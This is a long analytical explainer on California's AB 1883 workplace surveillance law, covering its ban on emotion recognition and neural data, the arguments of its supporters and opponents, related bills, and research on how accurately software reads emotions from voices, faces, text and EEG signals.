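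Whether Patty is lawful then depends on whether it reads emotions. If it only detects that someone said "please" or "thank you", it is probably lawful, because people say both even when they are in a terrible mood. The company says it aims to coach employees rather than track individuals, but the law does not distinguish between the two. A coaching tool that inferred feelings would be unlawful, while a tool that counted each named employee's polite phrases would probably be lawful. If Patty also judged how cheerful employees sounded, it would be in much the same legal position as the tone coach.

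A dashboard camera that detects drowsiness from a driver's eyelids does not collect neural data, so its use is unlawful only if drowsiness counts as an emotional state, which is an unnatural reading. Even if a court accepted that reading, the employer could still argue for a safety exemption. Cameras that detect phone use or a missing seat belt are more clearly lawful, because neither has anything to do with emotion. The enacted text seems to prohibit the in-vehicle tools that worried the business coalition only where they also look for an emotion such as anger.

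The EEG fatigue cap has the same purpose as the driver camera but a much weaker legal position. Wenco's SmartCap measures brain activity directly, so its data is neural whether or not fatigue is an emotion. An employer could argue that the cap's AI, if it has any, analyzes the data but does not collect it, though this is doubtful for the reasons given above. A better argument is that the law exempts safety uses, since mines use the cap to prevent accidents. Under the May draft, the employer would have lost if the cap's AI made inferences from neural data. Under the enacted wording, the result depends on how a court reads section 1581(b), so an employer that wants to be sure of complying would need to avoid the cap. Employers could not make the safety argument for the headsets that Emotiv markets to them as a way to improve their return on investment.

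Sentiment scoring uses AI to label the mood of written messages, such as positive, negative or frustrated. The enacted ban covers inferences from text, so a system that reports a named employee has seemed frustrated all week is probably unlawful. A vendor could argue that the software classifies the message, not its author. That argument is more convincing for a filter that flags insults or threats than for a dashboard of employees' moods. It is also uncertain whether the ban covers reports that show only a team's average. The ban concerns "an individual's emotional state", but software may have to score each person's messages to calculate the average.

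The same reasoning could apply to a manager who pastes an employee's emails into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether the employee sounds angry. The chatbot did not gather the emails, so the manager could argue that it is not a surveillance tool. But the definition also covers a system that "facilitates the collection" of employees' communications, and an enforcer could argue that the email system and the chatbot together are such a system.

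Employers often use keystroke loggers, which record what someone types, to measure output. This is surveillance, but it does not reveal an emotional state or collect neural data. The California Farm Bureau said the bill would severely restrain tools including productivity monitoring and worksite access monitoring. The final text restricts neither unless the employer adds a forbidden use, such as AI that estimates stress from the rhythm of a person's typing.

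An ordinary security camera is lawful for the same reason. AB 1883 also allows cameras with facial recognition, because legislators removed the limits on that technology in July. Other laws, such as AB 1331 on workplace bathrooms, still restrict where employers can put cameras. If a camera comes with software that detects unease, the employer can comply by leaving that feature off. An employer that uses the feature to watch employees is probably reading their emotional state, and its main defense would be that it does so to ensure safety.

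## The case for a ban, and for a broader one, made by unions and privacy groups

California privacy law often gives people rights over their data, such as seeing it or having it deleted, but relies on them to use those rights. Supporters of AB 1883 instead wanted to ban some workplace tools. Their fullest arguments are in two April 2026 letters to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one from the California Federation of Labor Unions and one from Oakland Privacy. The committee reproduced both in its analysis of the bill for the 16 April hearing. The two groups were defending a much broader bill than the one Governor Newsom signed, so some of their arguments fit the enacted law better than others.

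### Feelings, wages and consent

Oakland Privacy described people's silent thoughts and their feelings on a given day as "literally what privacy is made of". It argued that workers "are not owned by their employers" and have only agreed to provide services. In its view, an employer that pays for eight hours of telephone work can check whether the agent answered the calls, gave correct information and stayed polite, but has no claim to know whether the agent was lonely or bored.

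The Federation said brain sensors could let employers work out opinions and feelings that workers "have not chosen to share". Software that tries to detect how an agent feels behind a cheerful voice also takes away the agent's choice to keep those feelings private.

One difficulty with a ban is that many jobs involve showing emotion. Restaurants want friendly servers, and supervisors have always listened for irritation in an agent's voice, though they hear a few calls and forget most of them. If a supervisor may do this, it isn't obvious why software may not. The Federation answered that AI tools reach further because they can combine live monitoring with data from a worker's social media, web browsing and credit scores.

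If a contract requires a polite greeting, the employer can check that the agent gave one without inferring what the agent felt. The enacted law draws roughly this distinction, letting employers count polite phrases but not infer moods. This reasoning applies less well to a cap that detects a truck driver's fatigue from brain activity, because alertness is part of driving safely.

Some workers might agree to the monitoring, but Oakland Privacy argued that the balance of power between employer and employee is very different from that between business and customer. An employee who refuses a headset may lose their income, while a shopper who dislikes a store's data policy can shop elsewhere. Committee staff also wrote that people should not have to give up their privacy to get a job.

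Workers also can't consent to monitoring they don't know about. Supporters of AB 1898, the failed bill on notice of workplace AI tools, cited a 2025 study by ExpressVPN in which only 22% of workers knew when their employer was monitoring them. *AB 1898* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a March hearing, includes their letter. ExpressVPN sells privacy software, so it benefits from such findings. Notice alone would not make workers any freer to refuse a tool, which is why supporters wanted a ban as well.

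This argument is weaker where workers have a union, because a union can refuse on everyone's behalf. SB 947, the new law on automated discipline, reflects this. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a union contract can waive the law's protections if the contract meets certain conditions, including protecting workers from "algorithmic management". AB 1883 has no such waiver, although the Federation sponsored both bills. The difference fits the view that access to workers' feelings should never be bargained away, but nobody has given that as the reason.

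### Wrong readings and the workers who get them

The Federation also argued that the tools make mistakes, and that these affect some workers more than others. Software trained on biased data may miss cultural differences in how people express themselves and label some speech "aggressive". If the software then reports to a supervisor which agents needed the most prompts, its mistakes look like poor performance by those agents.

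Committee staff took the same view in their analysis of AB 1898. Drawing on work by the UC Berkeley Labor Center, they wrote that biometric tools tend to perform worse for people of color, women, older workers and people with disabilities, and that scientists do not agree that emotions can be reliably measured from faces or voices.

The Federation's most concrete example of harm was the Uber Eats driver whose account the company deactivated after facial recognition failed to identify them. The case shows how a software error can put someone out of work, but it has little to do with the enacted law. The software was checking the driver's identity, not their emotions, and AB 1883 no longer restricts facial recognition. It also no longer protects independent contractors, which many delivery drivers are.

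Oakland Privacy added that the technology would often be used on "California's most poorly paid and vulnerable workers". These workers usually have less savings and fewer other job offers, so the consent argument is stronger for them. The Berkeley center's research gives some support, though it covers automated management in general. It found that employers in warehousing, gig work and other frontline industries sometimes let automated systems discipline or dismiss people with little or no human review. Neither letter includes figures on who is subject to emotion recognition or brain sensors, and the examples of people wearing brain sensors range from mine workers to employees whose employers want them to concentrate better.

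### The examples of named companies

The Federation and Bryan relied on five examples involving named companies. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and the enacted law covers only two of the practices.

The best-documented example is Cogito's call-center software. Kevin Roose described MetLife's use of it in *A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss*, a 2019 *New York Times* article that committee staff cited. The software showed agents a coffee cup when they sounded tired and a heart when they didn't sound empathetic enough. MetLife said it was using the software with 1,500 call-center employees. Cogito also publicized its work with Humana. The Federation mistakenly wrote that Verint was "formerly known as Cogito", but Verint is a separate company that bought Cogito in 2024. The reports about MetLife and Humana are several years old and don't show that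 either insurer uses the software in California today. If one does, AB 1883 almost certainly forbids the prompts about mood.

Emotiv makes EEG headsets and earbuds. The Federation quoted it as telling employers that understanding a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" was the key to a better return on investment, but the quotation leaves out some words, so it is hard to tell exactly what Emotiv was promising. The Federation did not name any employer that uses the headsets on its staff. AB 1883 covers the headsets, though an employer that used them to prevent accidents might claim a safety exemption.

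The other three examples concern union organizing. The Federation's letter does not identify a document, date or customer for Perceptyx's "union vulnerability index". So the letter is at most evidence of a sales pitch and doesn't show that any employer bought such an index.

Bryan's example of Whole Foods is better supported. *Business Insider* reported in April 2020 that the company used a heat map to score its stores on their risk of unionizing. The score was based on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and the distance to the nearest union office.

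It is well established that Google's meeting alert existed, but the allegation that it alerted managers is more disputed than Bryan's account suggested. Bloomberg reported in October 2019 that some Google employees had accused the company of building a browser tool to spy on organizers. They said it would report anyone who created a calendar event with more than 100 participants or more than 10 rooms. Google denied this and said the tool only showed a pop-up reminder to think twice before filling so many calendars.

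AB 1883 does not forbid any of these three practices as described. An employer cannot tell an individual's emotions from a store's turnover rate or the size of a meeting. Perceptyx's index could fall under the ban if the software used AI to read individual employees' feelings from their survey answers, but an employer could build such an index without doing that.

The broader bill might not have stopped tools that predict which workers might organize either, though supporters implied it would. The spring versions prohibited using surveillance tools to infer information about workers "engaging in" protected activity, and these predictions are mostly about people who have not started. A court might have read the clause broadly enough to cover predictions, but the text did not mention them.

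The worry about organizing extends beyond these three companies. Committee staff described wearable devices that record how long workers spend in break areas and which of them spend time together. An employer could use that information to spot an organizing drive without predicting anything, and AB 1883 generally does not ban these devices. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became the bathroom law, cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that some workers felt constant monitoring discouraged organizing.

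### Too inaccurate to trust and too revealing to allow

Supporters described the same tools as unreliable and as a threat to workers' most private thoughts. These complaints seem at first to conflict, because software can reveal what workers feel only if it reads their feelings correctly, which would seem to weaken the claim that it is unreliable.

Two complaints about these tools, that they expose workers' feelings and that they get those feelings wrong, are partly compatible because every tool is right about some people and wrong about others. Suppose a program labels 100 workers as distressed and is right about 70 of them. It has exposed the feelings of those 70 and mislabeled the other 30. The supervisor can't tell which workers were mislabeled, and any of the 100 may face consequences.

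A wrong reading can also force a worker to reveal private information. An agent whom the software wrongly labels as hostile may have to explain a stammer, a hearing problem or a recent death in the family to correct the error.

Employers can also keep brain recordings and could later analyze them with software that may get much more from an EEG signal than today's software does. That is a reason to ban collecting neural data, as AB 1883 does, even if current interpretations are poor.

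As the tools improve, the argument from error gets weaker and the argument from privacy gets stronger. If error were the only problem, legislators could have allowed any tool that passed an accuracy test, or set the ban to expire after a few years. AB 1883 does neither, so even a perfectly accurate emotion reader would be unlawful. Evidence of error shows that the tools do damage now, but it can't by itself justify a permanent ban, which has to rest mainly on the arguments about privacy and consent.

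If a tool's output had no connection with how people feel, it would reveal almost nothing about them, and supporters' privacy argument would shrink to an objection to being recorded and judged. The case for banning emotion recognition would then depend on the harm done by false labels. In its letter, the Federation hedged on the tools' accuracy, calling their data "potentially unreliable" and writing that brain sensors "supposedly" show when a worker is tired or stressed. Committee staff said that accuracy remained an open question.

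### What supporters still wanted

On the day of the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated the "strongest AI guardrails anywhere in the country" in a press release, though its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said there was "clearly still work to be done". Annette Bernhardt, a technology policy adviser at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told Merchant that the unions had "put the first big stake in the ground". But she said there was "much more to be done" to establish workers' rights over technology, because employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management had "literally no rules of the road".

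That last phrase is an exaggeration because, as Oakland Privacy noted, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) already gives employees of larger businesses some rights over their data. But Bernhardt's own research supports her broader point. In a May 2025 guide that committee staff used for AB 1898, she and a colleague described software that ranks workers, predicts their behavior and directs their work minute by minute. AB 1883 affects these systems only if they read emotions or collect neural data.

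Other bills from the same two-year session show what supporters wanted to add.

| Bill | Main provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1331 | Bans most surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
| SB 947 | Requires a human check when software drives discipline or dismissal | Signed; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| SB 951 | Adds details about AI to mass layoff notices | Signed |
| AB 1898 | Would have required 90 days' notice of AI tools | Stopped in committee, 14 May 2026 |
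| AB 2027 | Would have limited the use of workers' data to train AI | Stopped in committee, 14 May 2026 |
| SB 238 | Would have required employers to report surveillance tools to the state each year (2025 version) | Stalled in committee |

AB 1898 would have required employers to give workers a notice explaining what each AI tool was for, what data it collected, how long the employer would keep the data and which decisions the tool might affect. Employers would also have had to disclose any quota the tool enforced and the penalty for missing it. An early version would in effect have let workers block a tool by refusing to sign the notice. That provision would have addressed the consent problem directly, but legislators removed it by March. GovBuddy's *AB 1898* (2026) records that the Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped the bill on 14 May, the same day it let AB 1883 through.

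Two other bills that would have required notice also failed. Merchant reported that Newsom vetoed one, which would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members. The other, SB 238, passed the Senate by 27 votes to 10 in June 2025. But its author canceled an Assembly hearing set for 1 July 2026, which left it in the privacy committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2026). Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* does not list it among the workplace AI bills that had passed by the end of the session.

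The notice that SB 951 requires is about layoffs. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) builds on an existing rule that employers must warn workers 60 days before certain mass layoffs and closures. When AI or other automation is a substantial cause, employers must now also state how many jobs it is replacing, which tasks it will take over and what type of system is involved. An earlier version, described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice and barred employers from discharging affected workers during that time. Neither version requires employers to tell workers that software is listening to their calls.

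The first version of AB 2027 might have changed workplace monitoring more than AB 1883 did. It would have let employers collect and use worker data only as "strictly necessary" to administer the employment relationship and meet certain obligations, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2027* (2026). Under that rule, an employer would probably have had to justify using a keystroke logger, which AB 1883 does not restrict.

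Amendments in April narrowed AB 2027. The version in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2027* (2026) only barred employers from using a worker's personal information to train AI to replicate, automate or replace that worker's job. The committee stopped this version too, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026).

SB 947 fills more of the gaps in AB 1883 than its usual description suggests. Besides regulating discipline and dismissal, it bars employers from using an automated decision system to violate labor or civil rights laws, or to infer an employee's protected status under FEHA, the state's employment discrimination law. Legislators removed nearly identical clauses on surveillance tools from AB 1883 in July. SB 947's versions are narrower because they cover only software that produces something like a score or recommendation and materially affects people, which excludes an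 ordinary camera.

SB 947 offers less protection for organizing. It forbids employers to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights, so prediction alone would not violate it. An employer could apparently keep a list of likely organizers as long as it did not punish anyone on the list. *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described an earlier version that would have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. That ban could have covered an index of likely organizers if the index used data about individuals.

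The human check in SB 947 could also miss errors in the data. When an employer relies primarily on software to dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the decision but may use the same data as the software. The employee can ask for a description of the data but has no right to correct it. AB 1221, Bryan's 2025 bill, would have required employers to let workers correct surveillance data used in discipline and to adjust the decision within 24 hours if a challenge succeeded, according to Proskauer's *Somebody's Watching Me* (2025).

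The failed AB 1898 covered independent contractors, as AB 1883 did until August. All four signed workplace laws are written for employees. One clause of SB 947, on punishing people for using their rights, refers to a "worker" without defining the term. A contractor might try to rely on that clause, but the rest of the law refers to employees, so a court could easily treat "worker" as a leftover from an earlier draft.

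None of the four signed laws limits how closely an employer may measure output, so an employer can still log every pause in an employee's work. AB 1898 would have made employers disclose their quotas but would not have capped them. SB 947 applies only when an employer uses output data to discipline or dismiss someone, or for a purpose it prohibits.

The enacted text of AB 1331, in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026), gives employees some protection from surveillance, but only in workplace bathrooms. The 2025 version also covered locker rooms, changing areas, break rooms, cafeterias and lactation spaces. It would have let workers leave tracking devices behind when off duty and barred employers from forcing them to have a device implanted. The unions' press release described the enacted text as a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, but it applies to surveillance tools with or without AI.

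The law has gaps even in bathrooms, where employers may check tracking devices when an employee enters and leaves. The 2025 version allowed these checks only if the employer did not use them to monitor how often someone went, but the enacted text omits that condition. Employees generally have a right to leave a device outside, but this may not help someone whose employer measures idle time. Amazon workers have reported that bathroom trips count as "time off task", which the company measures with handheld scanners. A scanner left outside would still show that the worker had stopped scanning.

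## The case against the bill made by businesses and public employers

The two coalitions that fought AB 1883 complained mainly that its wording would also cover ordinary equipment and useful software. Neither argued that employers should be free to read their employees' feelings. The business coalition wrote that it appreciated the bill's intent, and the public-employer coalition said it sympathized with the concerns behind it. Their complaint fitted the bill well in February and March, but it applies much less to the enacted law because later amendments met most of the specific objections.

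### Cameras, email archives and the word "identifies"

The business coalition made its fullest case in a letter to the Assembly privacy committee, which the committee's April analysis quotes at length. The coalition first argued that the March text defined workplace surveillance tools broadly enough to include security cameras and mail servers, and banned any such tool that "identifies" workers engaged in protected activity, even if the employer was not looking for them.

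A camera over a company's entrance will film a strike there, or two employees who meet in the open to talk about forming a union. If the employees use company email instead, cybersecurity programs will process their messages and a server will probably store them. In each case, the employer could arguably have broken the law just by running its usual systems.

Such a literal reading would have made most workplace cameras in California unlawful, and a court might well have rejected it. But workers could sue under the March text, so an employer might have had to pay to defend a lawsuit to find out.

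The same lobby had made this argument before. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance* said that the bill that later became the bathroom law "functionally prohibits the use of surveillance in every California workplace".

Bryan removed the word "identifies" three days before the privacy committee's hearing, so the committee printed a letter about wording that was no longer in the bill. In July legislators deleted the whole rule on protected activity. A camera over an entrance still counts as a surveillance tool, but this no longer affects employers that don't use AI for either of the two forbidden purposes.

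### Six uses the coalition wanted to keep

The coalition also listed six uses that it thought the bill should allow. Some involve recognizing faces and others studying movement or judging behavior, so different amendments addressed different uses.

| Use on the coalition's list | Amendment that met the objection | Position under the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is on site in an emergency | 18 May | Lawful |
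| Detecting shouting or calls for help | None | Lawful unless the software infers an emotion, such as fear |
| Detecting unsafe driving | None | Lawful unless the software infers an emotion, such as anger |
| Studying employees' gait to organize a warehouse | 2 July | Lawful |
| Spotting thieves, missing persons or suspicious people | 18 May in part, 2 July in full | Lawful unless the software judges how nervous employees look |
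| Flagging inappropriate behavior with customers | None | Depends on whether the software judges words or moods |

The coalition kept theft on its list after the May amendments, which allowed facial recognition but did not let employers discipline or dismiss workers based on inferences from it. An employer that catches an employee stealing usually wants to do one or the other. For uses that concern safety, an employer might also rely on the law's safety clause, though its meaning is disputed.

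The last item is the coalition's best remaining example. Suppose a bank wants to catch call-center agents who bully customers. It can probably use software that searches the calls for insults and threats, but it can't use software that detects anger or contempt in the agent's voice. Agents can be cruel without insults or threats, so the lawful tool will miss some of the bullying. The bank can probably analyze callers' voices, however, to protect its agents from abuse.

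Oakland Privacy told the committee that the Chamber would offer "convincing sounding edge case applications" and that other methods could do all of these jobs just as well, but it didn't compare any methods. The claim is plausible for emergencies, when an employer can check badge records to see who is in the building, and for warehouses, where a supervisor can watch how people move. It is less convincing for a call center that handles thousands of calls a day, because human reviewers can listen to only a few of them. There the ban has a real drawback, and supporters have to argue that privacy outweighs it.

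### Rules on results instead of a ban

The business coalition objected to a "blanket prohibition". As an alternative, it accepted that guardrails might be needed on how employers use the tools, or on "when they can be used for an adverse employment action", such as a dismissal.

The May version of the bill restricted facial recognition only in discipline and dismissal. Bryan never wrote a similar rule for emotion recognition, which could have let software coach workers on their tone while keeping the results out of disciplinary decisions. The coalition's letters, as quoted in the committee papers, contain no wording for such a rule either.

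Guardrails on how employers use the readings could prevent most of the lost pay and jobs that bad readings would cause, while keeping the tools' benefits. But they wouldn't be enough if the harm is that an employer learns what a worker feels, because that has already happened by the time the software produces a label. Guardrails are also harder to enforce than a ban, since a supervisor who has seen a worker labeled as hostile can dismiss the worker over a missed target and never mention the label.

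California passed a law of the kind the coalition described, SB 947, which requires a human check when employers rely on software to discipline or dismiss people. The California Farm Bureau, listed as an opponent of AB 1883 until July, also opposed SB 947, saying it was "targeting and regulating low-risk applications". Opposing one law doesn't mean a group opposes all guardrails, but without proposed wording, it is hard to know what rules the business coalition would have accepted.

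### Contractors and local rules

Every version of the bill until August covered independent contractors. The business coalition objected that contractors are often hired for a limited time to do a specific job, and that their contracts set the terms. It wrote that treating them like employees was "at odds with prior legislation and court decisions", but it named none in the quoted letters. The argument makes sense for a consultant who negotiates a fee and conditions, but less so for a delivery driver, who has to accept an app's standard terms or find other work.

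Bryan fully met this objection on 13 August, leaving only disputes over who is really a contractor. The August amendments also partly addressed the coalition's complaints about private lawsuits and the state's enforcement costs.

The coalition wanted AB 1883 to override city and county ordinances, because different requirements in different places are "often a compliance nightmare", but the enacted law leaves in place any local ordinance that gives employees equal or greater protection. AB 1883 would therefore not stop a city from bringing back the ban on gait analysis that legislators removed in July, and a company with warehouses in five cities might have to run them under different rules.

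The problem is hypothetical for now, since the coalition named no city that has or plans such an ordinance. Employers in California already deal with local minimum wages above the state's, but changing a monitoring system from city to city could be harder than changing a pay rate, so the objection still has some merit.

### What public employers feared

The public agencies' coalition argued that agencies could not safely run jails, hospitals, buses and schools without surveillance tools. The California Special Districts Association signed the coalition's letter in March. Hernandez (2026) explained why in *CSDA Goes on the Record to Protect Workplace Technology Flexibility*, writing that the bill defined a tool so broadly that it could hinder "routine equipment for security, daily operations, or public health".

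The coalition's letter to the Assembly privacy committee gave the examples of GPS trackers in county trucks, which show where employees are, and chat software, which shows when someone is working. Both "passively collect" information that might reveal union organizers, though agencies don't install them for that purpose. The coalition said it was unclear how a court would interpret the bill, and feared that a reasonable reading could prohibit such tools outright.

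This objection, like the business coalition's point about cameras, addressed the March text, and the April amendments met much of it. Some of the worry could reasonably have lasted until July, because under the May version an investigator who checked door records for fraud and inferred from them who had attended a union meeting might have broken the law. The enacted law has no such rule.

In April, Assembly Appropriations Committee staff expected the bill to impose significant costs on local governments. The state would not have to reimburse them because private employers faced the same requirements. The staff also expected the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation to be among the most affected state agencies. By August, after legislators had narrowed the bill, Senate Appropriations Committee staff described the cost to state bodies found using prohibited tools as "likely minor, if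 any". They gave no estimate for local agencies, but narrowing the bill also reduced what those agencies have to change.

### "Images from science fiction"

In the same letter, the public-employer coalition wrote that some technologies in the bill "conjure images from science fiction". Staff of the Assembly privacy committee called this inaccurate and said companies were already selling the tools. They cited Affectiva, an MIT Media Lab spinoff that analyzes faces and voices for emotional responses; RecFaces, which offers to identify people by their walk; and Wenco's SmartCap, which measures fatigue from brain activity. Staff concluded that "these tools are real" but left open whether they work as advertised.

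The three examples show that the products exist, but they are weaker evidence about their use in workplaces. The cited Affectiva page describes a product for researching human behavior, not for monitoring employees. Of the three, staff described only SmartCap as a product for use at work.

Staff also treated the coalition's passing mention of science fiction as a claim that needed an answer. The coalition's real concern was that the bill's breadth "could sweep in routine or innocuous technologies". Staff had answered that concern better just before, by saying that under the April amendments agencies could keep their surveillance technology but could not use it for a few invasive purposes.

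### Fraud, security and employees with more protection

The public-employer coalition wrote a new letter for the Senate hearings in June and July, when the bill still had all seven prohibitions. The coalition opposed any legislation that would compromise security or its members' ability "to conduct investigations into fraud, waste, or abuse". For example, an agency that suspects an employee of claiming false overtime might compare time sheets with door records, camera footage and the location of a work vehicle, which the enacted law allows.

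The bill would stop an agency investigating false overtime from using AI to judge how nervous an employee sounded in a recorded interview. The safety clause would be little help, because false overtime isn't a safety issue. The coalition's quoted letters don't mention such tools or suggest that agencies depend on reading emotions to investigate fraud.

The other main argument in the June letter was that lawmakers should not regulate public agencies "in response to private sector labor concerns". The coalition wrote that state law protects public employees' right to bargain and that most of these employees have a property interest in their jobs. The government therefore can't dismiss them without due process, which usually includes telling them the reasons and letting them respond. A county clerk whom software wrongly labels as hostile could challenge the label before losing the job, a right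 that many private employees don't have.

Only an exemption for public agencies would have met the coalition's objection. No amendment added one, and the enacted law still includes public bodies in its definition of employer.

The argument is reasonable against strict rules on how agencies discipline people, but weaker against a ban on reading emotions. Due process helps an employee who is about to lose a job, but it doesn't help one whose supervisor merely knows from a dashboard that the employee has been unhappy all month. Unions that represent teachers, school staff, firefighters and other public employees supported the bill, which suggests they didn't think collective bargaining was enough.

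The CCPA's data rights don't cover people who work for government agencies. Oakland Privacy told the committee that extending privacy protection to public employees was a reason in itself to pass AB 1883.

### Why the opposition lasted

Senate staff listed the same 55 opponents on 14 August, the day after Bryan removed private lawsuits and contractors from the bill, and on 24 August, three days after the last amendments. The business coalition's position is easier to explain than the public employers', because everything it objected to in its last letter in the papers on CalMatters, quoted on 1 July, survived in some form: the ban on emotion tools, stricter local rules and enforcement by the Labor Commissioner. The bill also still applied to public agencies.

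These are inferences, because the letters that staff quoted don't explain either coalition's position on the final text. The Senate's last floor analysis reprinted the public employers' outdated June letter, including its warnings about door badges and chat software. In the same analysis, supporters were quoted from an equally outdated letter, in which they praised limits on facial recognition that were no longer in the bill.

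Some opponents reused old material. Fresno County's objection in the final Assembly analysis begins by warning that the bill "could vastly complicate the routine work of local governments". The same sentence, with "would" instead of "could", appears in CSAC's *AB 1331 Opposition Letter Template* (2025), which the counties' association wrote for its members to send against the earlier bathroom bill.

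The California Farm Bureau likewise kept its description of AB 1883 almost unchanged for months. Its *Numerous Bills Restricting Common Workplace Technologies Advance* (2026), published on 17 April, said the bill "severely restrains" productivity monitoring and worksite access monitoring. Its *Labor and Regulatory Oversight Bills Advance* (2026), published six weeks later, added that the bill would make it harder to manage operations and keep workplaces safe. The group's September article repeated the April description nearly word for word and attributed its opposition to "burdens on employers".

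But at least one opponent had read the bill correctly. The California Hospital Association accurately described the narrowed ban in its bill tracker, yet after the final vote it still gave its position as "Oppose Through Coalition". A coalition member like this may have stayed opposed only to stay with its allies.

The official lists of opponents do not reliably show which groups changed their position. The Chamber was missing from the Senate privacy committee's list of 21 opponents on 29 June but was back on the labor committee's list two days later. Fresno County was missing from both August lists, yet Assembly staff quoted it as an opponent at the end of the month.

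Lobbying filings don't show how much the Chamber, the counties or the unions spent on AB 1883. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report their spending every quarter and to name the bills they tried to influence, but they don't have to break the total down by bill.

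## Whether software can read emotions and brain activity

Legislators banned emotion recognition at work without deciding whether it is accurate, which committee staff called an open question. A University of Michigan researcher quoted by HR Dive wrote in March 2025 that the technology's ability to measure emotions "remains controversial and contested". Tests published since then provide clearer evidence, though the answer depends on what counts as accurate.

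Most tests compare the software's labels for recordings with those given by human listeners. But listeners can be wrong about what a speaker feels, so software can match them perfectly and still misread the speaker. Good results on laboratory recordings may also not hold in a call center.

### How software turns a voice into an alert

Voice-based systems differ in their details, but most follow roughly the same steps:

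1. The software cuts the audio into short overlapping frames, typically about 25 milliseconds long.
2. It measures the pitch and loudness of each frame, and the tempo and pauses across many frames. Newer systems often replace these measurements with features that a large speech model has learned from thousands of hours of recordings.
3. A second model, trained on recordings that people have labeled, turns the features into a category such as "frustrated" or a score such as 0.7 for frustration.
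4. The software compares the score with a threshold that the vendor or employer has chosen.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the software shows the agent a prompt, adds the event to a supervisor's report, or both.

Many systems also analyze the speaker's words. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that won a 2025 research contest on recognizing emotions in natural speech. It transcribes each recording and runs the audio and the transcript through separate models. Fourteen classifiers combine the results in different ways, and a final layer learns how much weight to give each classifier. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025), written by the contest's organizers, also highlights the value of combining sound and text.

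The labels in step 3 matter most for what the software can learn. The contest used MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast clips. At least five people recruited online labeled each clip, choosing from categories such as angry, sad and neutral, according to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025). Nobody asked the speakers how they had felt. A model trained on these clips learns to predict how listeners would label a voice.

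### Faces, written messages and brain signals

Software that reads faces usually starts with muscle movements. Psychologists have a standard list of 46 of them, called action units, and the software looks for combinations. For example, raised inner eyebrows, a lowered brow and downturned corners of the mouth typically indicate sadness. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* notes that most products detect only some of the 46. One version of FaceReader, a widely used research tool, detects 20 and uses them to choose among six emotions and a neutral state.

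The simplest way to detect emotion in a written message is to look up each word in a list that rates words as pleasant or unpleasant, then average the ratings. A newer method is to ask a general-purpose language model to pick an emotion for the message.

Brain sensors measure a signal from the body directly. In an EEG, electrodes on the scalp or forehead or around the ear pick up tiny voltages. Software splits the signal into frequency bands, including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) and alpha (about 8 to 13). The strength of these two bands tends to change as people tire. A formula or trained model converts the changes into a fatigue score, and a score above a threshold sets off an alarm.

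### Agreement with human listeners

Software matches human labels much better on acted speech than on natural speech. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested general-purpose models that accept audio. The best, OpenAI's GPT-audio, identified the intended emotion in up to 91% of recordings of sentences written to express one of six emotions. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, with seven possible labels, it scored between 54% and 61%. It did slightly better on that dialogue with the transcript alone than with both the transcript and the actors' voices.

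*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across 35 collections of recordings in 15 languages. Its measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100, penalizes missed cases and false alarms, and gives every emotion equal weight. After extra training on each collection, one speech model averaged 66 on acted speech and 40 on speech from sources such as podcasts and talk shows.

Without the extra training, the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse than conventional systems on all 30 collections that allowed a comparison. Their scores also depended heavily on how the request was worded. For one model, the gap between the best and worst wordings was more than 20 points on 11 collections. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a manager who asks a chatbot whether an employee sounds angry might get a different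 answer by rewording the question.

MEDUSA, the contest winner, labeled 43% of the test clips correctly. The test had equal numbers of clips for eight emotions, so random guessing would have scored 12.5%. A call-center product may have an easier task, because it might only need to separate frustrated agents from everyone else. The 43% therefore indicates how hard it is to recognize emotions in natural speech, but it can't be used to estimate how often such a product is wrong.

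Some clips have no agreed emotion for software to identify. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reported that human labelers reached no agreement on about 19% of the contest's training clips. High scores in older research may also be unreliable. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites an earlier finding that about 81% of papers using one popular collection of acted speech had results that others could not reproduce, mainly because researchers had no standard way of dividing the recordings into training and test sets.

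Emotion can be harder for software to read when a speaker's words and voice conflict, which is common in call centers, where agents follow polite scripts whatever their mood. Jing and Laban measured how far the emotion in speakers' words differed from the emotion in their voices. GPT-audio made more mistakes when the two conflicted, whether the speech was acted, conversational or spontaneous. The effect was modest and varied by emotion. In several comparisons, conflict was associated with fewer mistakes on angry and sad speech, perhaps because those voices are distinctive. Software may therefore find it easier to label an irritated agent reading a cheerful script than a bored one.

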